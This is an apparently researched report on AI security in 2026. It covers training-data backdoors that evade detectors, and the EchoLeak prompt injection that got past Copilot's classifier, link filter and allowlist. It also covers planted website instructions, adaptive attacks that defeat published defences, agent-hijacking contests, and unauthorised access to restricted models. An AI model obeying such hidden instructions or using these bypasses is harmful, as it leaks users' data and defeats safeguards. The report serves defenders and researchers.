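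The method depends on the poison appearing in the model's output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random outputs from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. Some poisoned models have no separate trigger to find. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a trigger scanner flagged none of 18 such models, even though the text it extracted from each one contained pieces of the planted content.

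An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable. Riaz and Yu (*Low-ASR Backdoors*, August 2026) did this with image classifiers. They trained a classifier to give any image with a certain pattern the label the attacker wanted. Then they trained it on images with the same pattern but the correct labels, and stopped when the backdoor worked only occasionally.

Four detectors caught the strong backdoors but missed the weakened ones. One of them, FreeEagle, flags any model with a suspicion score above 1. The strong backdoor scored 2.5 and the weakened one 0.2. The detectors rely on a consistent response to the trigger, and the extra training had removed most of that consistency.

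The attacker in this scenario supplies the finished program and keeps a copy. Even an unreliable backdoor is then usable, because the attacker can test many images privately and submit only one that works. The attacker could also use the copy to compute an ordinary adversarial example, which took about 30 steps of adjustment on a clean program. On the weakened program, adjusting an image that already had the trigger took about two steps. The backdoor's effect also survived image cleaning that removed 80 per cent of the ordinary adversarial examples.

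Someone who posts poisoned text on the web has no such copy and cannot tune how often the backdoor fires. Riaz and Yu caution that their results may not carry over to language models, but testers face a similar problem there. If a backdoor fires once in every 1,000 uses of its trigger on average, even a tester who knows the trigger needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fire. A popular product that receives the trigger a million times would misbehave about 1,000 times. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document backdoor was this unreliable, although nobody had intended it to be.

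### Filtering, provenance and limits on actions

Filtering is difficult because a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, even for a large model. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 into a crawl. An attack with 100 documents failed in the 2025 experiment, so to leave fewer than that, a filter must catch more than 90 per cent of them. If the attacker gets 10,000 in, it must catch more than 99 per cent. The filter will also reject some honest text. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of a collection of 100 million documents, the developer loses a million good documents to remove a few thousand bad ones.

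Developers can instead check provenance, the record of where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard pictures that don't match their hashes. Six datasets adopted the idea. Hashes block the expired-domain attack on pictures the maintainers have already checked, but they can't show that the original pictures were safe. Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

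The same researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while volunteers reverse bad edits. They estimated that a day's delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. No comparable group of volunteers checks the rest of the web. A developer can give less weight to anonymous pages, but would then lose much of what ordinary people write.

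Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. The attacker also has to wait, perhaps for many months, to learn whether the poison worked, which makes the attack unattractive to a criminal who wants quick money. But even a cheap attack could force a developer who finds the backdoor late to repeat the pretraining at great expense.

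Because no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues, like Microsoft, recommend limiting the agent's access and requiring human approval for risky actions. They also recommend isolating the agent and checking its commands before they run. These controls don't require anyone to find the trigger, and they apply equally to malicious commands the agent picks up after training.

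## Hidden instructions that take over AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, send email, browse websites or run programs. Even an agent with no backdoor can pick up a malicious command from an email, web page or other document it reads while working. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this form of prompt injection "agent hijacking". The attacker needs no account with the AI company and may never see the agent's replies.

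### Why models confuse data with instructions

Most software can keep commands apart from data. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, the programmer can send the command and the name separately, so the database treats whatever someone types into the name field as a name, even if it is a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next from the whole sequence.

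Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the user's request priority over text in a document. This priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the software enforces it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that free-form language, unlike a date or a postcode, has no fixed format for a program to check. Users also sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a manual for installing a program.

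Keeping the planted text away from the model is hard because reading documents is the agent's job. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked a secret marker through 950 runs of agents built on five leading models. The planted text reached every model, so the differences in safety depended on whether the agent then stored the text, passed it to another agent or acted on it.

The harm from an injection depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can only summarise web pages, an injection can spoil a summary. Willison (2025) calls a more dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. An agent that manages someone's email usually has all three. Some attacks don't require all three. For example, an agent that can delete files can do damage without sending anything out.

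### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. When an employee asks something, Copilot retrieves the documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential data. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

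In the threat model, the attacker has no login and can only send email to the organisation. The attack requires an employee to use Copilot in a way that leads it to retrieve the email, but not to open the message or click on anything. The hidden instructions then tell Copilot to find the most sensitive information available to it and put that information in a web address. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever the model was processing at the time. That could include internal files and messages.

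Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack had to pass three of them:

- **A classifier for prompt injection.** The email's instructions read like an ordinary request to a human colleague, so the classifier did not flag them.
- **A filter that removed outside links from answers.** The filter missed a less common way of writing a link.
- **A list of approved sites.** Copilot's window loaded images automatically, but only from approved addresses. A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request, so it carried the data out.

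The employee didn't have to click anything because the image loaded automatically. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The attack would have cost almost nothing to use, but someone first had to find a way past each defence. Reddy and Gujral's timeline places both this work and the report to Microsoft in January 2025, but doesn't list its cost or the hours it took. The researchers had to defeat the classifier, but they bypassed the list of approved sites by using a service Microsoft trusted. The attack depended on every step, so fixing any one of the three defences would have stopped this version.

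Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, and customers did not have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, which also reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft said that attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak therefore has no known victims, but an attack designed to leave the user with nothing to report would be hard to notice, and the assurance comes from Microsoft, whose product was at fault.

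Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a product in use. Willison, however, describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Many of the earlier versions needed the user to click a link.

### Instructions planted on live websites

Criminals and pranksters have started planting instructions too. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt injections it had found on live web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was an instruction for AI systems to credit a particular person with the page's content and recommend him as a consultant. Others were instructions for an agent to delete files, reveal a secret key or pay $5,000 through PayPal.

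Forcepoint found the planted text but did not show that any agent obeyed it. The common phrases Forcepoint lists are crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, a tactic developers have known about for years. An attacker who posts such text on a web page can still profit if only a few poorly protected agents with payment details read it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most researchers who propose a defence test it against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, tailoring the attacks to each defence's design. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

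The main automated method was a search in which a language model wrote an attack, was given the defended system's response and used it to write a better attack. The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. MetaSecAlign is a specially trained model, while the other seven defences can be added to an existing model. The table shows the results for each of those seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

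| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting: marks off trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching: repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard: filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI: filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
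| Model Armor: filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON: compares two runs of the agent | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard: filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave almost no protection. Reddy and Gujral recommend tagging external text so that the model treats it as untrusted. Spotlighting uses this approach, and its results suggest that tags alone would not have reliably fixed EchoLeak.

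The five defences not in the table did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, which its developers trained to resist injections, but the search raised the success rate to 96 per cent. Every attack the team tried on StruQ, another trained defence, succeeded. DataSentinel tests whether a document changes a model's behaviour on a dummy task, and the team redirected its model to the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy. The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed against 96 to 100 per cent of attacks.

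Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required. Out of context, such text looks like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate text. This explains why the stricter filters in the table prevented so much ordinary work. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and filters should catch the kind of crude text that Forcepoint found on websites.

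The base model made more difference than some of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. With Spotlighting, the rate fell to 47 per cent. The researchers believe a larger search would have succeeded more often, but they did not run one.

### What the adaptive results leave out

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their success rates do not estimate what a poor or unskilled attacker would achieve. The attacks still used few queries. At an assumed 10 cents per agent run, the median successful attack on PIGuard would cost $4.60, plus the fees for the model that wrote the attacks.

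The search received the agent's reaction to each attempt, which an attacker who emails a stranger would not see. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score. A real attacker could get some of this feedback by buying the same product and practising on a private account. That practice would add to the effort of discovering the attack, but using the finished attack would take one email.

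Knowledge of a defence can make an attack more likely to succeed. When the MELON defence protected the Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of its design.

Account bans make repeated jailbreak attempts harder, but they do little against hidden instructions. The agent reads the injection while using the victim's account, and the attacker is not a customer of the AI company. A company can block a sender or a website, but the attacker can easily switch to another.

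### Human contestants and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them.

The comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of people against one run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled individuals and automated search were therefore roughly equal, and the crowd did better than either because its members tried different things.

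Most human attempts failed. In one scenario with the Prompt Sandwiching defence, 7.8 per cent of submissions succeeded against Grok 4 and 0.2 per cent against GPT-5 Mini. Attacks succeeded more often against some defended agents than against undefended ones. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3 per cent without a defence and 23.8 per cent with the PromptGuard filter. This does not prove that the filter helped the attackers, since participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often to submit.

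The researchers conclude that a defence's good score on a fixed test may mean only that the test is weak. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defences. They also warn against relying on automated graders, which attackers can also fool. In one of their experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the score did not show whether the defence worked.

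### Training on more varied attacks

Training the Go program KataGo on attacks did not protect it against new versions of them, and agents have a similar problem. A study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each tool's attacks and tested it with three new ones.

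Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). In the worst case, new attacks took over the model trained on PISmith's collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller collection in 11. The gap could be chance in such a small test, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that each tool kept rewording a few successful tricks, so thousands of examples taught the model little more than a few hundred would have.

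The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques rather than new wordings. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Existing injections succeeded in less than half a per cent of attempts on average. Attackers that kept adjusting for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because the unprotected model was known to fail them.

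The training did not make the agent less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 62 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and 65 per cent after. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than PIPETTE, but the agent using it finished only 16 per cent of users' tasks because the filter discarded whole documents. PIPETTE's results are among the better ones for a defence against adaptive attack. However, the team that built it also tested it, and many earlier defences looked good until someone else attacked them.

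### The public contests

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants in a contest organised by Gray Swan and hosted by AISI made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every category of misbehaviour.

Indirect attacks, which hid instructions in sources such as websites and emails, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. Developers had evidently protected agents better against their users than against the documents the agents read. The Decoder reports an overall average of 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4 per cent, so the average must use a different base. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the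 organisers, gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent, which is close to the lower figure.

Zou adds that 15 to 50 per cent of successful attacks also worked on other models. An attacker can therefore develop an injection on a model that is cheap to query, or on a downloaded one that nobody monitors, and then try it on a better-defended agent.

Another contest, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, dealt only with indirect attacks. Participants had to hijack an agent and keep the user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants broke all 13 leading models in 272,000 attempts, an average of almost 600 per person. The accompanying paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes, so the companies whose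 models failed helped to publish the result.

In November 2026 Gray Swan ran a broader contest called Hazard Hunt. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 per cent of these broke a model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are per message, so they are not comparable with those from the earlier contests. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model, which suggests that most people who try to break a current model fail even after many attempts.

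### The state of defences in December 2026

Gray Swan's tracker gives the most recent comparison of models. In its prompt-injection test, the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds ranges from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, iAfrica reports. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model like Nemotron, failed 64.7 per cent of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

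A model that resists jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to prompt injections. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but in an earlier comparison on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, the model failed 20 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0 per cent of the time, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

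A single attack success rate for a model can also hide large differences between uses. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 78.6 per cent, depending on where the agent was working. The rates also depended on the number of attempts, which ranged from 1 to 200.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train on them. But it runs attacks collected from its contests on many models, so the score does not show how Gemini 4 Argon would hold up against an attack adapted to it over several weeks. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says attackers have moved from simple commands to long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to break Gemini 4 Carbon, but the tracker gives a rate of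 2.5 per cent for that model.

### What a 2 per cent rate means

If the 15 attacks in Gray Swan's test are independent and equally effective, the chance *p* that a single attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeds satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.023

which makes *p* about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation gives about 17 per cent for Nemotron, roughly a hundred times as much. The table shows how the risk grows with the number of malicious documents that an agent reads. The middle column shows what would happen if 2 per cent were the chance for each attack, as a reader might assume.

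| Malicious documents read | Gemini 4 Argon (0.16% each) | If the rate were 2% each | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (17% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 2% | 17% |
| 15 | 2.3% | 26% | 94% |
| 100 | 14% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The risk also depends on how many documents contain an attack. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 documents a month and one in 1,000 is malicious. It encounters 60 attacks a year, and at Gemini 4 Argon's rate the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9 per cent. A company with 100 such agents should expect about nine successful attacks a year.

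For an attacker who doesn't care which agents they take over, the number of agents matters more than the risk to each one. At the same low success rate, one malicious email to each of 100,000 agents would take over more than 150 of them. Software can send that many emails very cheaply, although spam filters would stop some of them.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If the failures all come from a few kinds of task, an agent that never does those tasks is safer than the table suggests, and one that does them constantly is less safe.

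### Limiting what an agent can do

Because no model resists every injection, some designers restrict what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the system decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to email the latest sales figures to Maria, it plans to open the sales file, copy the figures and send them to her. A hidden instruction in the file to send the customer list to someone else has no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

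Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard protect an agent through the structure of the system and do not depend on the model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left these three defences out of their main tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

These designs limit what the agent can do. It cannot plan every step of "deal with whatever the client asks for in her latest email" before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues say that the designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, and they recommend testing them on tasks where the next action depends on what the agent reads. A fixed plan also protects the choice of actions better than their content. If an attacker has changed the numbers in the sales file, the agent will send Maria the wrong figures.

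Another approach is to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. An agent that browses the open web can work without access to private files. An agent with access to private files can ignore messages from outside the organisation, and Microsoft reportedly added options of this kind to Copilot after EchoLeak. With these options on, Copilot may miss a relevant email from a customer. Blocking every route for sending data out is difficult, since EchoLeak used a service that Microsoft had approved. It also would not stop an agent from following an instruction to delete files.

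A less restrictive design lets the agent choose its own actions but checks the risky ones. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The Space Lab reports that none succeeded in 129 scenarios when safeguards scanned what the model read and a separate classifier reviewed risky actions before they ran. If the scenarios were independent, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The classifier is also a model, so an adaptive attacker can try to fool it too.

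Human approval does not depend on a classifier, but it slows the agent down and relies on the user to notice a problem. The 2026 contest showed that people can write injections that leave the agent's replies looking normal. An approval request is therefore more useful if ordinary software displays the exact recipient, amount or file, instead of the agent describing its next action.

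## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

A company that can't rely on safeguards to stop misuse of a model can limit who can use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

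### A model for selected partners

Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

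This skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first, so through Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

These limits on access took the place of safeguards that did not yet exist. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse for hacking, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Anyone who got past the limits would therefore probably have faced weaker safeguards than the public faced on Claude Fable 5 two months later.

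### The contractor's permissions and the guess

Most of what is known about the method comes from one person, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously for fear of reprisal. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They use bots to search GitHub and other websites for details that AI companies have left unprotected. One member also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software because they had done contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name.

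Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's article at length, reports that the group's remaining step was "an educated guess" about the model's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with people to help train their models, had revealed details of that format.

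Guessing a model's name can be enough to gain access if a system checks permissions too loosely. A program that uses a hosted model normally sends a key, which identifies the account, and the name or address of the model it wants. The server should check that the key is genuine (authentication) and that the account may use that model (authorisation). If the second check is missing or too broad, a key issued for one model also works for others that the user can name. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an outside security executive said that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". This fits the explanation, but his remark is second-hand. The group also claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the permissions were broader than the contractor's work required.

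Names that follow a pattern make poor secrets. If the only unknown part of a name were a date in the past two months, about 60 guesses would cover every possibility. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

The group probably spent very little money, and it got in within a day of the announcement. That does not include the work of the hackers who broke into Mercor, or the time the group's members had already spent collecting information about Anthropic, an amount nobody has reported. The attack also depended on access that few people have. By Bloomberg's account, a stranger who knew the model's location but had no permissions could not have used it.

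### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM. Another group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had chosen deliberately. Attackers like compromising a shared package because many companies install it on machines that hold their passwords and keys, so one malicious version can expose all of those companies.

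Lapsus$ allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about people Mercor had recruited. Mercor faces several class-action lawsuits, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company. This is far more damage than anyone has attributed to the use of Mythos Preview.

Tom's Hardware traces the cause back one step further, to LiteLLM's alleged reliance on fake security certifications from a supplier called Delve. A fake certification can persuade customers to trust a badly protected company, but it does not give an intruder access. The article also concludes that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic, a stronger claim than Bloomberg's account supports. The stolen details helped the group guess the model's location, but the guess was useful only because of the contractor's permissions. Someone who already worked with Anthropic's models might have known how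 the company named them without any stolen data.

Suppliers create the incentive problem Varian described, because LiteLLM and Mercor each had less to lose from the exposure of Mythos Preview than Anthropic did. Anthropic could not secure LiteLLM's software or Mercor's network itself, but it could decide which models a contractor's account could access.

### What the group did and what Anthropic confirmed

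The group used Mythos Preview regularly for at least two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. According to Bloomberg's source, the members wanted to play with new models and had no interest in causing harm. They gave the model tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. Screenshots and a demonstration can show that the group had access, but they can't rule out that a member used it for hacking. Anthropic's logs would be better evidence of how the group used the model.

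On 22 April, Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of an outside vendor, one of a small number that help develop its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm the guess, the link to Mercor or the claim about other unreleased models, which all come from Bloomberg's source.

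A later risk report from Anthropic gave more detail about what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April. It found that some workers at outside companies that label data for it had used a security flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that programs use to log in. The workers used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks.

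Anthropic's account matches Bloomberg's story on the month, the model and the type of worker, but not quite on the method. Bloomberg's source described a person who already had permission and a group that guessed a location, while Anthropic described a flaw that gave contractors a key. If both accounts concern the same incident, the attack probably took more technical skill than the first reports suggested. Otherwise, people at vendors got into the restricted model in two ways.

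In the incident Anthropic confirmed, the company learned of the problem from an outsider. Monitoring for dangerous requests would not have flagged someone building a website. Checking whether each account used only the models its owner was authorised to use could have revealed the problem, whatever the prompts contained.

### An amateur's resources and an insider's access

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) considers how AI companies can prevent the theft of their models. It ranks attackers by "operational capacity", which is roughly what they can devote to a single operation:

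| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

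The fourth and fifth categories mainly describe states. RAND defines a security level to match each category, so a company at level 3 should probably be able to stop criminal groups and insiders but not a determined government.

The Discord group fits RAND's first category in the money it spent and, as far as anyone knows, the time. But the first two categories assume an attacker who starts with no access to the organisation, and the third includes insiders. A contractor with valid permissions is close to an insider, even when a supplier pays them. The group's success therefore does not show that an amateur without a contractor's help could have done the same.

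David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, drew a stronger conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A government could probably have recruited a contractor or stolen one's login, but that doesn't show that one did.

Lindner also argued that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it or losing control of a login, the chance of at least one leak is

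1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

The reported route went through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, so having far fewer Glasswing partners would not have closed it.

### Using a model and stealing its weights

RAND's ranking concerns theft of a model's weights, and nobody has reported that the group took any. A person who uses a model through a vendor's account has no copy of it, so Anthropic can end the use by closing the account. Anthropic cannot take back stolen weights, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards.

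Stealing the weights is also harder. The thief has to reach the machines that store them and move a very large file out unnoticed, about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Lapsus$ allegedly took twice that amount from Mercor, so size alone is not much protection, but a company can restrict how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights. A thief who gets the weights out still needs enough expensive processors to run the model.

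Unauthorised access through a vendor can still do lasting harm. If the group had spent its two weeks looking for software flaws, its members would still have known about any they found after Anthropic closed the account. They could also have saved the model's answers and used them to train a weaker model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with answers to harmless chemistry questions.

### Whether the group defeated heavy defences

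There is a reasonable case that it did. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and made restricted access its main protection, but the restriction failed on the first day. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) questions whether the limited release was effective. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

The opposing view is that Anthropic had never defended this route heavily. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the breach shows the risk of restricting a model through vendor environments instead of technical controls. Anthropic's later report supports this view better. The company admitted that its first risk report, published in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate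 and label models' answers, and had held 133 million chats there with the filters against biological weapons switched off. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

A company is unlikely to have put much effort into defending a system that it left out of its own risk assessment. The admission is weaker evidence about the Discord group's access if the group's contractor worked on some other system, but the apparent breadth of that person's permissions also suggests a lack of effort. Anthropic had also been careless with information about the model before the launch. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune* first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

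The second view fits the evidence better. The group avoided Anthropic's main systems and used a neglected route, as theories of weakest-link defence predict. The case is poor evidence that an attacker with few resources can defeat strong protection. It is also poor evidence of how strong Anthropic's other defences were, because there is no sign that the group attacked them.

The obvious fixes are ordinary computer security measures. A company can restrict each contractor's account to specific models, revoke access when the job ends, and check for accounts using models they weren't assigned. These measures cost far less than training a better safeguard classifier, but they slow down evaluators who need to switch between models.

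Anthropic widened access on 6 October 2026 by introducing three tiers for security professionals, who can apply to use advanced hacking abilities with fewer blocked requests. The tiers include a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The tiers can limit what each account can access, but they can't stop an approved user from sharing a login.

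## Three researchers reach OpenAI's code, July 2026

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, got into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and used one of them to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. They started from OpenAI's public help forum and wrote much of the attack with Anthropic's Claude. Unlike the group that gained access to Mythos Preview, they had no contractor's permissions.

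### From the help forum to the code

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a forum program that another company develops and hosts. Members can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) explains that the team suspected this shared sign-in could lead from the forum to other OpenAI services. The attack had four steps:

1. The team had examined Discourse before and considered it a hard target, so they looked for flaws in the software it depends on. Discourse passed certain uploaded pictures to a library called libheif. The installed copy had a memory flaw that let a specially made picture run commands on the server, which gave the team control of the forum.
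2. When someone signs in to the forum with an OpenAI account, the forum receives a token, a piece of data that vouches for that person. Some of the tokens on the server also worked on ChatGPT, according to Digital Trends. Anyone who controlled the forum could therefore take over active members' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, without the members clicking on anything.
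3. OpenAI employees used the forum too. The team took over the account of one whose Codex was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code.
4. Codex can copy code from a connected repository and propose changes to it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains. The team sent the employee's Codex a prompt to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository.

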